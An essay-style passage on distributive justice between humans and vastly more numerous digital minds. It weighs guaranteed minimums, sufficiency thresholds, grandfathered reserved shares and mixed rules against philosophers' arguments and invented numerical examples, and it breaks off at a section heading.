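Someone can have a guaranteed minimum of resources and still have no influence over anything beyond their own life. Shulman and Bostrom compare special protection for humans to the protection that societies already give minorities with expensive needs, such as the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British Royal Family. The rhino example is worrying because rhinos have no say in how much land they get or whether the protection continues, even though many people work hard to keep them alive.

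Setting the floor in bits of power wouldn't necessarily help. Heitzig and Potham require their measure of power to depend only on how attainable a person's possible goals are, not on what the goals are about. A person who could choose any one of a million meals would have about 20 bits, while someone who could only accept or refuse a change in the law would have 1 bit but might have much more control over the future. An AI could therefore meet a floor of 20 bits by offering a large enough choice of meals.

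One could instead guarantee each agent some influence over collective decisions. *On guarantees, vetoes, and random dictators* studies this for voting with lotteries, where the group assigns each outcome a probability. An agent's guarantee is the level of welfare it can secure by voting safely, however the others vote. For example, if there are more outcomes than voters, each voter could veto one outcome, so everybody could avoid the one they like least. Another method is to pick one voter at random and do what that voter wants.

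These methods do little for humans who are vastly outnumbered. With 10^22 voters, there would rarely be enough outcomes for everyone to have a veto, and a voter chosen at random would be human about once in a trillion decisions. A joint veto for humans on a few questions, such as any cut to their guaranteed minimum, would protect them much better while leaving digital minds free to decide nearly everything else. But voters would no longer have equal influence, and someone would again have to decide who belongs to the group with the veto.

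People may reasonably disagree about how much it matters in itself to lack influence. Many people today have almost no effect on national politics and live well. Still, a person whose security depends on others choosing to keep paying has less power than their current resources suggest, whether or not those people would actually stop.

### Keeping a floor at the right level

A minimum that is adequate at first can become inadequate without anybody deciding to cut it. If the AI guarantees a fixed amount of money and prices rise by 3% a year, the minimum loses half its value in about 23 years and about 95% in a century. A faster economy could make this much worse. If prices doubled every month, an annual allowance would buy only a sixty-fourth as much after six months. So the AI would need to index the minimum to prices or wealth, and update it as fast as they change rather than once a year.

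A floor linked to the average holding falls as agents multiply, so it becomes too low for humans when digital minds vastly outnumber them, which is when humans need it. Suppose the floor is half the average. With 10^10 humans and 10^10 digital minds, each agent is guaranteed 2.5 billion units. With 10^22 digital minds, the guarantee is 0.005 units, far too little for a human.

Linking the floor to the price of what humans need would prevent absolute dilution. The AI could instead provide food, energy and housing directly, so that rising prices wouldn't reduce what people receive. Either way, the floor would take more from others if digital minds competed for the same land. It also wouldn't prevent relative dilution. If the economy doubled every year while humans' needs stayed the same, the floor's share of the economy would fall to about a millionth of its original size in twenty years.

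Linking a joint human floor to the total would keep that fraction constant. But if the economy shrank or the number of humans rose, each person's part could fall below what they need. It seems best to give humans whichever is greater, enough to meet their needs or a small fixed fraction of the total. In the invented example, a fraction of 10^-5 would take very little of the total and would make each human 100,000 times richer than subsistence requires. The right size for this fraction depends partly on how much counts as enough and partly on whether existing beings have a claim to a reserved share.

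### Guarantees under risk

An absolute floor requires that nobody ever falls below the minimum, which an AI can't guarantee in an uncertain world. Suppose it reduces each person's chance of falling short to one in a trillion per year. With 10^10 humans, there is still about a 1% chance each year that somebody does. If 10^22 digital minds had the same protection, about ten billion of them would fall short every year. If the floor is a strict constraint on every possible future, no plan satisfies it, and it gives the AI no basis for choosing between plans.

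Heitzig and Potham recognise that requiring long-term human power never to decrease might make the problem infeasible, and they instead treat power as the quantity to increase. Such a requirement could also prevent people from using their power. When an AI carries out an irreversible order, the person who gave it can no longer change their mind. Heitzig and Potham's AI would sometimes ask for confirmation first but would eventually obey. An AI that could never let someone's power decrease might have to refuse the order.

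The AI needs a limit on the acceptable risk of a shortfall, for example a one in a million chance per person per year. If it had to minimize this risk before doing anything else, it could nearly always reduce the risk a little further with more guards or larger stores, so it would spend the whole budget on safety and never reach its other aims.

A floor also needs a separate and much stricter limit on the chance that a large part of the group falls short together. Suppose each of 10^10 people has a one in a million chance of falling short each year. If the risks are independent, about 10,000 people fall short in a typical year. If everybody depends on the same system, there could be a very long time when nobody falls short, and then everyone does at once. Each person's risk is the same in both cases, but humanity could recover from the first and might not survive the second. The limits should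 also allow for the speed of digital society. If events happened a thousand times faster, a risk of one in a million per year of ordinary history could become one in a thousand per calendar year.

Reserves are probably the most practical protection. If the invented budget covers one year, a store that could support every human for ten years would take a billionth of it. Spreading the store across many places would reduce the chance of losing all of it at once. A ten-year store for 10^22 digital minds would take the entire budget, so a floor for every agent would be much harder to protect with reserves than a floor for humans alone.

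## Sufficiency thresholds

A guaranteed minimum determines what an AI provides first, but not how it treats agents who already have more. A sufficiency threshold covers those agents by marking the level at which an agent has enough, so that its claims on others weaken or end. The threshold and the minimum can be at different levels. For example, an AI could guarantee each human one unit of resources but still treat a human with ten units as having a strong claim to more, up to a threshold of 1,000 units. A human with a million units could keep them but would have no special claim to further help.

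### Having enough

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the idea its best-known form in *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987). He argued that if everyone had enough money, it would not matter morally whether some had more than others. On his account, people have enough when they are content, or could reasonably be content, with having no more. This level may vary with a person's aims and circumstances, as *Is Harry Frankfurt's 'Doctrine of Sufficiency' Sufficient?* (2016) explains. Frankfurt's standard therefore allows a human to need more than a digital mind. It would also allow an agent with grander aims to need more than a human, unless those aims are unreasonable.

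Paula Casal (2007) separated two claims that views like Frankfurt's often combine. The positive thesis is that it matters that people live above a certain threshold, free from deprivation. The negative thesis is that some further requirements, such as equality or priority for the worse off, don't matter above that threshold. Farrelly (2007), in *How Sufficient is Sufficiency?*, reports Casal's conclusion that principles of sufficiency can supplement but not replace principles of equality and priority.

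Shields (2012), in *The Prospects for Sufficientarianism*, defends the weaker view that we have weighty reasons to make sure people have enough, and that once they do, our reasons for giving them more change in kind but needn't disappear. Timmer (2021), in *Justice, Thresholds, and the Three Claims of Sufficientarianism*, argues that all sufficientarian views give priority to benefits below the threshold, and do so for its own sake, not just as a means to equality. This priority can be absolute, so that no gain above the threshold outweighs one below it, or weighted, so that a large enough gain can. The difference matters a great deal to a small group that shares the world with a huge one.

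### Why numbers might stop counting

The best argument for absolute priority concerns tiny gains to very many people. In *Equality, Priority, and Compassion*, Crisp (2003) imagines ten people with a welfare of 1 and 15,000 people with a welfare of 98. Relieving the pain of the ten would raise each of them to 51, while giving each of the 15,000 a really good chocolate would raise them to 99. Suppose we give less weight to gains the better off someone is, so that the first unit gained by each of the ten counts for 100 and each chocolate counts for 3. The chocolates then score higher than the pain relief, by 45,000 to 37,750.

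Giving the chocolate less weight only raises the number of people needed to reverse the result. With 10^22 people, a weight of about 4 × 10^-18 per chocolate would be enough to reverse it. Alternatively, we could count each extra beneficiary for less when the beneficiaries are well off. Crisp objects with his Beverly Hills case, in which we can give fine wine either to ten rich people or to 10,000 people who are slightly richer. He thinks it would be absurd to favour the ten so strongly that the numbers in the other group hardly count.

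Crisp concludes that priority for the worse off disappears once people are doing well enough. He sets the threshold where an impartial and compassionate spectator would stop feeling compassion. Non-trivial benefits to anyone below it take absolute priority, while above it we might simply add up welfare. Temkin (2003), in *Egalitarianism Defended*, disputes this reading of the Beverly Hills case, partly because it also threatens the view that equality matters.

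If Crisp is right, a threshold gives humans strong protection without mentioning them. Suppose 10^22 digital minds have enough and one human is about to fall below the threshold. No improvement for the minds, however large, could justify letting the human fall. Humans get no special priority once they have enough, so later agents might find this rule easier to accept than one that favours humans however rich humans become.

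### Shortages below the line

A threshold is less helpful when there isn't enough for everyone. Under one simple version, the AI maximises the number of agents who have enough. Suppose a human needs one unit and a digital mind needs 0.001 units. There are 100 humans with half a unit each and 500,000 digital minds with 0.0009 units each. The AI could take all 50 units from the humans and give each digital mind the 0.0001 units it lacks. The humans would starve, but they were already below the threshold, so the number of agents with enough would rise by 500,000.

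Timmer says that defenders of thresholds should specify whom to help first when they can either lift someone over the line or help someone far worse off who will stay below it. Crisp's version gives more weight to benefits that are larger, reach more people or go to people who are worse off. He considers a choice between freeing one person from a torture chamber and relieving the migraines of several thousand people just below the threshold. He notes that we can put enough weight on the size of the benefit to free the tortured person first. Similarly, an AI could refuse to starve 100 humans in order to give each digital mind a small improvement.

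This doesn't help if the digital minds have as much to lose. Suppose one unit would keep alive either one human or a thousand digital minds, all with equally good lives ahead. They are equally badly off and would benefit equally, so if numbers count at all, the thousand minds should get the unit. A rule that maximises the number of agents with enough gives the same answer. To save the human, the AI would have to ignore numbers or value a human life more than a digital one.

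In the invented example, the AI wouldn't face this choice until there were about 10^23 digital minds. Before then, the AI can give humans a thousand times what a digital mind needs, because minds with more than enough have weaker claims. A threshold therefore protects agents with large needs while resources are plentiful, but may disadvantage them once resources run short.

### A surplus that goes to one group

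With 10^22 digital minds, meeting everyone's needs takes about a tenth of the hypothetical budget and leaves 9 × 10^19 units. On a strong reading of the negative thesis, it doesn't matter who gets the remaining units. The AI could give them all to the minds owned by one firm, or even to a single mind.

The view that inequality above the threshold doesn't matter is much less plausible for power than for fine wine. When the rich enjoy better wine, nobody else becomes less secure, but an agent with nine tenths of all resources could probably take what everyone else needs. Even someone who cares only about whether agents have enough should therefore care how an AI divides power above the threshold, because large inequalities could leave others without enough later.

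Shields's view leaves room for this concern. *Why not More Equality?* describes Shields as agnostic about whether inequality above the threshold matters, rather than indifferent to it. Agnosticism may be reasonable for a philosopher, but an AI with a surplus to allocate has to decide how to allocate it.

Another possibility is to add an upper limit. *Sufficiency, Limits, and Multi-Threshold Views* considers whether those who believe in sufficiency should also accept limitarianism, the view that nobody should have too much. For power, a sensible limit seems to be the point where an agent could push others below the sufficiency threshold. The limit would have to apply to coalitions as well as individuals, because a million copies with the same goals could act together even if each copy stayed below the limit. The AI enforcing the limit would probably exceed it, so everyone else would still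 depend on that AI's good behaviour.

### What counts as enough power

The lowest plausible threshold is survival. But if an agent's power is the logarithm of the ratio of its resources to its needs, an agent with just enough to live has 0 bits of power, so this threshold is hardly high enough for an AI that aims to empower every agent.

Real options are a more promising standard. Martha Nussbaum's capabilities approach lists things that people should be able to do, such as live in good health, move about freely and form relationships, and sets a threshold for each. A list like this is better than a single number of bits because an AI couldn't make up for a lost freedom with many trivial choices. Richard Arneson objects that he can't see how to identify a unique level at which someone has enough of a capability. Crisp replies that compassion can supply the level. This may work for suffering,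 but it seems a poor guide to power, since we may feel little compassion for a comfortable person with no control over their future.

A threshold can also be too high to be useful. With 10^22 digital minds, the invented budget couldn't give every agent even 4 bits. If the threshold were 10 bits and the AI divided resources in proportion to need, every agent would be below it, so nobody's claims would have weakened. The AI would have to rely on whatever rule it used for agents below the threshold.

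The most demanding standard is a say in common decisions, which Nussbaum also includes in her list. This is hard to guarantee because a person's influence depends on how many others take part. Suppose 10^10 humans all vote the same way on a yes-or-no question, while each digital mind votes at random. With 10^16 digital minds, the typical gap between the minds' yes and no votes is about 10^8, so the humans practically always win. With 10^22 minds, the typical gap is about 10^11, and the humans' choice decides the result only about 8% of the time.

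Even this requires that the minds have no shared leaning. If each of the 10^22 minds had a 50.00000001% chance of voting yes, the yes votes would lead by about two trillion, and the humans would have practically no chance of changing the result. Every human could be equally rich in all these cases, so material security doesn't prevent humans from losing their say as other agents multiply.

One response is to use different thresholds for different things. Cholewa's *Sufficient Level and Beverly Hills* proposes a fixed, objective threshold and another that moves with relative fairness. An AI could similarly use a fixed threshold for material needs and personal options, and a moving one for influence. But a moving threshold can't give everybody a substantial say in the same decision. If each agent had to control a thousandth of the outcome, at most a thousand agents could take part.

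An AI could avoid part of this problem by keeping many decisions local. In a body of 1,000 voters, one vote breaks a tie about 2.5% of the time if the others vote at random, however many agents exist elsewhere. Humans could keep real influence over their own towns, or even their own planet, this way. They would still have almost no influence over wider questions, such as how much energy humans receive, unless they had a special protection like a joint veto.

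### One threshold for different kinds of mind

If a threshold applies to every agent on the same terms, we don't need to define who is human. The simplest such threshold would be a fixed level of welfare or power, but Crisp shows that this can have strange results. He imagines 1,000 humans in considerable pain, whose welfare we could raise from 6 to 20, and a contented dog, whose welfare we could raise from 3 to 4 with better biscuits. If the threshold is 5, giving the dog better biscuits takes priority over relieving the humans' pain. Crisp is prepared to take this conclusion seriously, though he recognises that many people will find it counterintuitive.

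A fixed threshold for power has similar problems. A controller with two settings has at most 1 bit of power, so it falls below any higher threshold. An AI that treated the controller as an agent and could improve it would have to do so before giving anything to humans above the threshold.

Crisp also discusses Jeff McMahan's idea of *fortune*, which measures how well individuals are doing relative to the lives their psychological capacities make possible and to the lives of others in relevant comparison classes. The contented dog isn't unfortunate, because it is hard to see how its life could have gone better. This kind of threshold doesn't refer to any species, but it depends on capacities that designers can choose. A firm could build a digital mind with capacities so great that almost nothing would count as enough for it, or so limited that it would be entitled to almost nothing.

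A combination might work better. If T is a fixed level of power and c is the most power that an agent could use with its present capacities, its threshold could be

t = min(T, c).

With T at 10 bits, the controller would have enough at 1 bit and a superintelligence at 10. This stops designers from claiming more by building minds with enormous capacities, though they could still owe a mind less by deliberately limiting its capacity. It also allows for differences in need, since a digital mind would reach 10 bits with about one unit and a human with about a thousand. Designers could still exploit the rule by building inefficient minds, as they could with an inequality-averse total.

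A fixed upper level also means that what counts as enough doesn't change when other minds do better. Crisp thinks we shouldn't raise the threshold even if the universe contains trillions of beings far better off than anyone on Earth, because about eighty years of high-quality life here seems enough for any being. This standard is harder to apply to minds that run at different speeds. A digital mind running a thousand times as fast as a human would live through eighty years in about a month. Its claims to a longer life would weaken after that month if subjective time counts, but only after 80,000 years of experience if calendar time counts.

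Any sharp threshold also makes small mistakes serious, since an AI that placed an agent just on the wrong side could ignore an urgent claim or give absolute priority to a minor one. *Sufficiency or Priority?* (Benbaji 2006) describes a weaker version in which priority falls continuously to zero as an agent approaches the threshold. Small mistakes would then matter less. But this version counts the number of people and the size of their gains both above and below the threshold, so enough small gains to the well off could again outweigh a human's serious need.

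### Newcomers below the line

Giving absolute priority to agents below the threshold places no limit on how much those above it may have to give up. Widerquist (2010) argues in *How the Sufficiency Minimum Becomes a Social Maximum* that this could leave nobody with more than just enough. He assumes that society can give every healthy person enough income but can't entirely prevent illness, accidents and crime from pushing people below the threshold. He also assumes that spending more would always help some of them. If small benefits for the well off never count against serious needs, society must spend everything it can spare on harder and harder cases.

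Widerquist gives the example of lowering the speed limit by one mile per hour. This barely inconveniences most drivers and prevents a few serious injuries, so absolute priority requires it. The same reasoning requires each further reduction until the roads are completely safe, there are no cars, or slower traffic pushes more people below the threshold than it saves. The chocolate industry would also have to close unless somebody found a way to transport chocolate and its ingredients without risking serious accidents.

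Digital minds could make this problem much worse. With 10^22 of them, many would fall below the threshold every year even if the risk to each were tiny. If more spending could always help some of them, their needs would take priority over anything humans held above it. Owners could also keep creating new minds without enough resources, until those minds' needs used up the whole budget. By then, humans who once held 5 billion units each would have had to give up everything above their own needs, and any further newcomers would compete with them for the rest.

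New digital minds differ from the people in Widerquist's examples because their need can be prevented at almost no cost, by not creating them, whereas curing a rare disease may be very expensive. Widerquist allows that people who fall below the threshold through their own choices may have weaker claims. A new digital mind didn't choose to exist, but its creator chose to create it, which is another reason to make creators pay first when they can.

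Widerquist thinks we should give some weight to small benefits above the threshold, even though we would then sometimes have to choose chocolates over pain relief. This is a modest concession when there are a few billion people, but with 10^22 well-off digital minds, it could be disastrous for humans. If a luxury for one mind counted for only 10^-20 as much as saving a human life, giving that luxury to every mind would outweigh saving 99 people. Giving no weight to gains above the threshold would remove this risk to human lives, but humans could then lose everything they have above it.

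Setting two thresholds, one for avoiding hardship and a higher one for having as much as anyone could claim, doesn't solve this. Widerquist points out that the higher threshold could become a maximum. Small gains between the two thresholds could also still outweigh lifting a few people out of hardship, if enough people received them.

A better rule might limit how much anyone above the threshold has to give up, for instance to a tenth of their surplus. Agents below the threshold would have absolute priority for that tenth, so no number of luxuries could outweigh a starving human's claim to it. In the example with 10^22 digital minds, a tenth of the surplus would support about 9 × 10^21 more minds. If owners created more than that, the new minds would compete with any humans who needed help, unless agents who already existed had a prior claim.

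## Shares reserved for those who were here first

An AI could give existing agents a prior claim by reserving a fraction of total resources for those who existed, or who already held resources, at a set date. Writers on climate policy call this grandfathering. A reserved share grows with the economy and doesn't depend on what its holders need, so it protects them against relative dilution even when nobody is short of anything.

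### Three ways to reserve a share

The simplest version reserves a fixed fraction for a whole group. Bostrom and Shulman, for example, suggest that existing humans should control about 10% of all resources. They think even the dead might have a claim, since we can arguably benefit them by carrying out their wishes. They suggest that past generations might get more than 1% of humanity's share.

The table shows what a reserved tenth does in the invented example, where a human needs one unit and a digital mind needs 0.001.

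| Digital minds | Units for each human | Units for each digital mind | Units for each digital mind under equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 1 billion | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| 10^22 | 1 billion | 0.009 | 0.01 |
| 10^23 | 1 billion | 0.0009 | 0.001 |

Humans lose nothing as others arrive, and each digital mind in the table has a tenth less than under equal shares. This hardly matters to the minds until there are 9 × 10^22 of them, when the other nine tenths of the budget only just covers their needs. With 10^23, each mind falls short, though equal shares would have given it almost exactly enough. (When there are only 10^10 digital minds, a tenth is less than humans would get from equal shares, so the AI should treat it as a minimum.)

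Nobody can reduce the human tenth by making copies, although the copying race would continue within the other nine tenths. Human population growth can still dilute each person's share. At 1% a year, that share would fall from a billion units to one in about 2,100 years. Mistakes about who counts as human would also have serious consequences. With 10^22 digital minds, a human the AI mistook for a digital mind would have 0.009 units instead of a billion, and a digital mind that passed as human would have about 100 billion times as much as before.

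Alternatively, the AI could protect each holder's percentage, so that someone with a billionth of the total always kept a billionth. If it did this for every holder, newcomers would get nothing except what holders gave, lent or paid them, because the existing percentages add up to 100. It could protect only a tenth of each person's percentage, but the reserved part would still follow the distribution of wealth on the chosen date, so anyone who owned nothing then would have no reserved share.

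A third possibility is a share that declines. If a group has a fraction e of the total at the start and would have a fraction p under equal shares per head, the AI could move from one to the other over T years by setting the group's fraction in year t to

s(t) = (1 − t/T)e + (t/T)p.

Suppose humans start with half of everything, the move takes 100 years, and there are 10^22 digital minds. Their share falls to a quarter after 50 years and 0.5% after 99. Because the budget is so large, each human still has more than 100,000 units on the day before the move ends. The next day each has 0.01 units, which is far too little to live on. A declining share therefore delays absolute dilution but doesn't prevent it, and people see very little warning of it in their own standard of living.

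### Continuity when advanced AI arrives

*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) gives a reason to protect existing holdings that doesn't depend on a particular theory of fairness. It concludes that whatever weight people already give to continuity among their aims, the arrival of superintelligence is a reason to give it more.

One danger is concentration, in which wealth or influence becomes more unequal. At the limit, one person, organisation or country owns everything. The other is permutation, in which future wealth depends less on present wealth. At the limit, the two are unconnected. Both dangers seem more likely than usual to become extreme during a transition to advanced AI. If machines replace most labour, more income goes to the owners of capital, who are a smaller group than wage earners. The first developer of advanced AI might gain a decisive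 advantage. Rapid change could ruin established firms and make a few gamblers extremely rich. Automated security could let a regime survive without wide support.

The argument applies only to people who dislike such shifts, whether on principle or because they expect to lose from them. It also leaves open which kind of share to reserve. Protecting everyone's percentage would prevent both concentration and permutation, but would preserve today's inequalities indefinitely. A fixed tenth for humanity prevents neither, since one person could end up with all of it. Bostrom and Shulman ask for a broad distribution of that tenth, which would be fairer but would be a large permutation for people who are now very rich.

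Bostrom and colleagues also offer a seemingly better reason for treating people differently according to when they exist. Everyone alive when superintelligence arrives bears some of the risk that it goes badly. They give the example of a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI, and argue that fairness requires giving her some of the benefits if things go well. People and digital minds created afterwards never faced that risk. But what people are owed for bearing a risk depends on how large it was, and it's hard to see why this should entitle anyone's distant descendants to a tenth of everything.

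A much smaller fraction might be enough anyway. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that 5% of world output could pay every human $40,000 a year if the economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size. If it grew much more, even 0.1% might be enough. They think the important thing in such a rich world is to make sure the fraction isn't zero.

Votes could work similarly. Bostrom and colleagues describe a system in which an initial population receives votes, and anyone who creates a new voter splits their own vote with it. Each "clan" therefore keeps the same total. If 10^10 humans and 10^10 digital minds started with one vote each, and every digital mind then made a trillion copies, humans would still have half the votes. This resembles setting a date to decide who founds a lineage, then giving each lineage one share. The drawback is that a copy has about a trillionth of a human's vote,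 even if the two are otherwise alike.

### First possession and Locke's proviso

Many people also think that those who first use something acquire a right to it. The classic version of this argument comes from the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke. Bovens (2011), in *A Lockean Defense of Grandfathering Emission Rights*, presents it as a story about an unmanaged commons that produces little. Some people fence off plots and farm them. Under Locke's proviso, they must leave enough and as good for others, which Bovens takes to mean that some people gain and nobody becomes worse off. They must also avoid waste by taking no more land than they can put to good use. The commons closes when further fencing would make somebody worse off. Some people then own large plots and others own none, but the process may still have been fair.

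It is less obvious whether owners must keep meeting these conditions after they have acquired something. Bovens thinks applying them strictly at every moment would make a travesty of property. If someone turns an eyesore into a beautiful orchard, the neighbours can't take the land back merely because they would now benefit from a park.

Circumstances can change so much that ownership becomes hard to defend. In a case from Robert Nozick, several people own wells, and then all the wells but one run dry. Nozick thinks the remaining owner may not charge whatever they like if their well survived by luck, but perhaps may if it survived because they looked after it. Bovens explains this by arguing that owners can lose their rights if others would gain enormously from the property or if they badly neglect it. The more others would gain, the less neglect it takes, and vice versa. In a severe housing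 shortage, for example, an owner who leaves a house empty for even a short time may lose it to squatters.

If we apply this to digital minds, a reserved tenth looks defensible when there are 10^16 of them, since each has millions of times what it needs. The case becomes much weaker as they approach 9 × 10^22. If there are N digital minds and each must have enough to live, humans can reserve at most

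10^20 − 0.001N

units. With 9.9 × 10^22 minds, that is 1% of the budget, or 100 million units for each human. A human who needs one unit and keeps a billion in reserve also looks most wasteful when others are going short.

Humans could reply that this shortage, unlike a drought, arose because someone chose to create more minds, so the creators should provide for them before anyone else does. This is a good reply to the creators but a weaker one to the new minds, who didn't choose to exist. The argument would also protect every agent that hadn't created others, including older digital minds, so it gives humans no special claim.

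Another limit of first possession is that humans haven't used most of what they would be reserving. Bostrom and Shulman point out that the overwhelming majority of future resources lie in space, even within the solar system, and conclude that existing property arrangements don't offer a stable framework for dividing them. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. If the invented budget were the Sun's whole output, a claim to the Earth's sunlight would give each human about 4.5 units, which is enough to live on but far less than a tenth of the total.

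### What the dispute over emission rights adds

The best-studied real case of reserved shares is the right to emit greenhouse gases. Governments have often given the largest allowances to those who already emit the most. The European Union's trading scheme required member states to give emitting businesses at least 95% of allowances free from 2005 to 2007, and at least 90% from 2008 to 2012 (Knight 2012, *What is grandfathering?*).

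Philosophers have mostly been hostile to grandfathering. Simon Caney wrote in 2009 that he knew of no moral or political philosopher who defended it, and later that it "seems perverse". He defines it strictly, as the view that a fair share of emissions depends on past emissions and that emitters should receive emission rights for free. His main objection is that it would leave poor countries unable to develop enough to meet their people's basic needs.

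Bovens accepts that a permanent rule of this kind would be indefensible but thinks past use should count for something. He imagines a lake on which people have put more and more boats. When the lake becomes crowded, the authorities license the existing boats and issue no new licences, so newcomers have to buy a licence from an existing holder. This seems reasonable, because a newcomer who can't get a licence can find another lake or another hobby. But a country that can't get emission rights may remain in dire poverty, and its poverty prevents it from buying them.

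Bovens doubts that we would give everyone living near a lake an equal fishing quota if we discovered too late that boats had nearly emptied it. He thinks we would probably respect earlier investments to some extent, but that this claim weakens over time. Someone who saved a well by hard work can appeal to that work, whereas an heir who spends their time surfing in Malibu can't. Bovens therefore wants emission rights to start unequal and steadily converge, and to take account of poverty, waste and past pollution.

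The comparison suggests that the same reserved share can be fair to some newcomers and unfair to others. A digital mind with 9,000 units is in roughly the position of the person without a boat licence, while one with 0.0009 units is worse off than the poor country.

Meyer and Sanklecha (2017), in *A Luck-Based Moral Defense of Grandfathering*, argue that Bovens's Lockean defence of grandfathering fails and offer one based on luck instead. Knight objects to the Lockean argument because a right to take unowned things seems fair only while everyone has it, and later generations arrive when nothing is left to take. This objection would be even stronger for digital minds, since almost all of them would arrive after everything had been claimed.

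Knight (2013), in *Moderate Emissions Grandfathering*, instead appeals to the burden of adjusting. Knight describes two equally rich agents, High and Low, who emit 10 and 5 tonnes and must cut their total to 10. Equal shares would halve High's emissions and leave Low's unchanged. Knight prefers to give High 6 tonnes and Low 4, because people have built their lives around what they could previously do. Past emissions still matter somewhat when a third agent, Poor, has a stronger claim than either. Poor might receive 6 of 10 tonnes when sharing with High, but 7 when sharing with Low.

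Under what Knight calls moderate grandfathering, past use is always one reason for a larger share, though other reasons can outweigh it. For humans, the strength of that reason would depend on what they rely on. People expect to keep their homes, their food and perhaps their influence over their own communities, but nobody relies on owning a billion times what they need. The difficulty of adjusting is therefore a much better reason to reduce humans' share gradually than to reserve a tenth for them permanently.

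Under a well-known plan called "contraction and convergence", each country starts with a right to its current emissions, and rights then move towards equal amounts per person by an agreed date while the global total falls. *C&C in Garnaut Report*, an extract from an Australian climate review, says that India promoted the plan and that official bodies in Germany and Britain discussed it favourably. Knight counts it as moderate grandfathering because past emissions affect what countries get during the transition.

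Equal shares per head would be a poor end point for digital minds, because copying would again increase a group's share and humans could starve. *Convergence formula* describes an option in which population growth after a cutoff year doesn't affect a country's share, so a country that keeps growing divides the same share among more people. This removes the incentive to copy. If the AI stopped counting when there were 10^10 humans and 10^10 digital minds, humans would permanently get half the budget. This is very generous to humans, but it would still leave each of 10^22 digital minds with five times what it needs.

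The emissions debate also suggests a way to make reserved shares less wasteful. In *Just Emissions*, Caney distinguishes a fair distribution of permits from a fair distribution of actual emissions, because the two can differ once people trade. Similarly, humans could own a tenth of all resources and rent most of that share to digital minds. The resources would then support many more minds than if they lay idle. But the minds would have to pay rent to humans only because humans arrived first, and minds with nothing to offer in return would still not have enough.

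### The date and the heirs

Any reserved share depends on a date, and the choice can seem arbitrary. Knight points out that a one-year base period counts a person's emissions from 364 days ago but ignores those from the day before that, though there is no morally important difference between them. A cold country might also have an unusually warm base year, emit less than usual, and receive too small an allowance. Knight suggests using people's average emissions per year of life instead.

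An average is less helpful when the number of agents changes quickly. If digital minds started at 10^10 and doubled every year, they would reach 10^20 in about 33 years. An AI that fixed shares by headcount at the start would give humans half of everything, while one that waited those 33 years would give each human only just enough to live on. Announcing the date of the count in advance would make things worse, because everyone who could copy minds would rush to do so beforehand. A date in the past would avoid the rush. The arrival of superintelligence might be a less arbitrary choice, because people alive then had to bear the risk, but it may not arrive at a single moment.

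Reserving shares for heirs is harder to justify than reserving them for the original holders. Knight thinks it is clearly unjust to base people's entitlements on what their long-dead ancestors did. Suppose a human child and a digital mind come into existence on the same day, a century after the cutoff date. With 10^22 digital minds, the child has a claim to about a billion units and the mind to 0.009, although neither has done anything to earn more than the other. Bostrom and Shulman's principle that origin doesn't affect moral status allows some unequal treatment, but a gap this large would need a very strong practical reason.

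The AI could limit reserved shares to the lifetimes of those who were alive on the date. This would work fairly well if people lived about eighty years. But Bostrom and colleagues expect advanced AI to make extremely long lives possible, so the original holders might keep their shares for thousands of years. Bovens's point about heirs wouldn't apply to them, and it would then matter more whether they were making good use of what they had.

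### If someone else was here first

Humans may not have the oldest claim to the accessible universe. Bostrom and Shulman's minimum of a quadrillionth of it per person assumes that no aliens have a claim. If first possession creates rights, a civilisation a million years older than ours could have reserved most of the universe long before humans evolved. An AI civilisation that settled a distant galaxy before humans got there would have a similar claim. On Earth, other animals were using the land and water long before people existed, and universal empowerment counts them as agents too.

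A rule that lets each group of existing agents reserve a tenth of the total can't apply to everyone, because ten groups would use it up. If each group could instead take a tenth of whatever remained, there would always be something left, but the twenty-third group would get only about 1% of the total. Humans who support such a rule are therefore relying on being among the first groups to claim a share.

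Locke's proviso, which requires those who claim resources to leave "enough and as good" for others, would help humans if an older civilisation turned out to have arrived first. That civilisation couldn't reserve so much that humans starved. Humans therefore have a selfish reason to include the proviso in any rule they propose, even though it would also limit what they could withhold from digital minds.

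### Choosing without knowing when one will exist

We can ask which kind of reserved share an agent would accept if it didn't know when it would exist. Suppose it has an equal chance of being any of 10^10 humans or 10^22 digital minds, and an agent's power is the logarithm of the ratio of its resources to its needs. Reserving a tenth of all resources for humans lowers a digital mind's power by about 0.15 bits and raises a human's by about 37 bits. But the chance of being human is only about one in a trillion, so the expected loss is about four billion times the expected gain.

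The answer reverses if the agent instead assumes an even chance of living before or after the date. It would then easily accept the reserved tenth, since it would have a good chance of gaining 37 bits and very little to lose otherwise. But this assumption gives each early human about a trillion times as much weight as each later mind, and the later minds could reasonably object. With 10^23 digital minds, the agent would also have an even chance of ending up without enough to live on.

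A limit on the speed of dilution seems more acceptable than a permanent fraction. The AI could ensure that no agent's holding falls by more than, say, 5% a year because of newcomers, and that it never falls below what the agent needs. At that rate, a human's holding would take about 435 years to fall from 5 billion units to one. In the first year, existing agents would release up to 5 × 10^18 units, enough to support 5 × 10^21 new digital minds. Those minds would later have the same protection, as would humans if they were the newcomers, so the rule wouldn't have to specify a species or a date.

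Under this rule, for a mind that runs a thousand times as fast as a human, 5% per calendar year is 5% per thousand years of experience, which may look much like a permanent privilege. The AI would also have to stop anyone from creating minds faster than existing agents released the resources to support them. Otherwise the protected agents' combined needs would eventually exceed the budget.

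## A guaranteed minimum with the remainder shared out, and what each rule demands

A reserved tenth can keep humans very rich while digital minds go short, and equal shares can starve humans while digital minds have ten times what they need. A mixed rule avoids both problems, at least for a while. The AI first gives every agent what it needs to live, then divides the remainder equally per head. If agent i needs m_i, and M is the sum of everyone's needs, agent i receives

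x_i = m_i + (B − M)/N,

where B is the budget and N is the number of agents.

In the invented example with 10^22 digital minds, the minimums of one unit per human and 0.001 per digital mind take a tenth of the budget, leaving about 0.009 units per head to share out. A human therefore gets about 1.009 units and a digital mind about 0.010. Equal shares would give everyone 0.01, so the mixed rule keeps every human alive and gives each digital mind only about a trillionth of a unit less.

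But it gives humans little more than survival. On the logarithmic measure of power, a human with 1.009 units has about 0.01 bits and a digital mind has about 3.3. The AI could instead divide the remainder in proportion to need, giving everyone ten times what they need. Each human would then have 10 units, and each digital mind would lose about a billionth of its holding. This seems clearly better for an AI that aims to empower every agent, though it would reward designers for building minds with large needs. Under either version, a human the AI mistook for a digital mind would starve.

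### Where the mixed rule breaks

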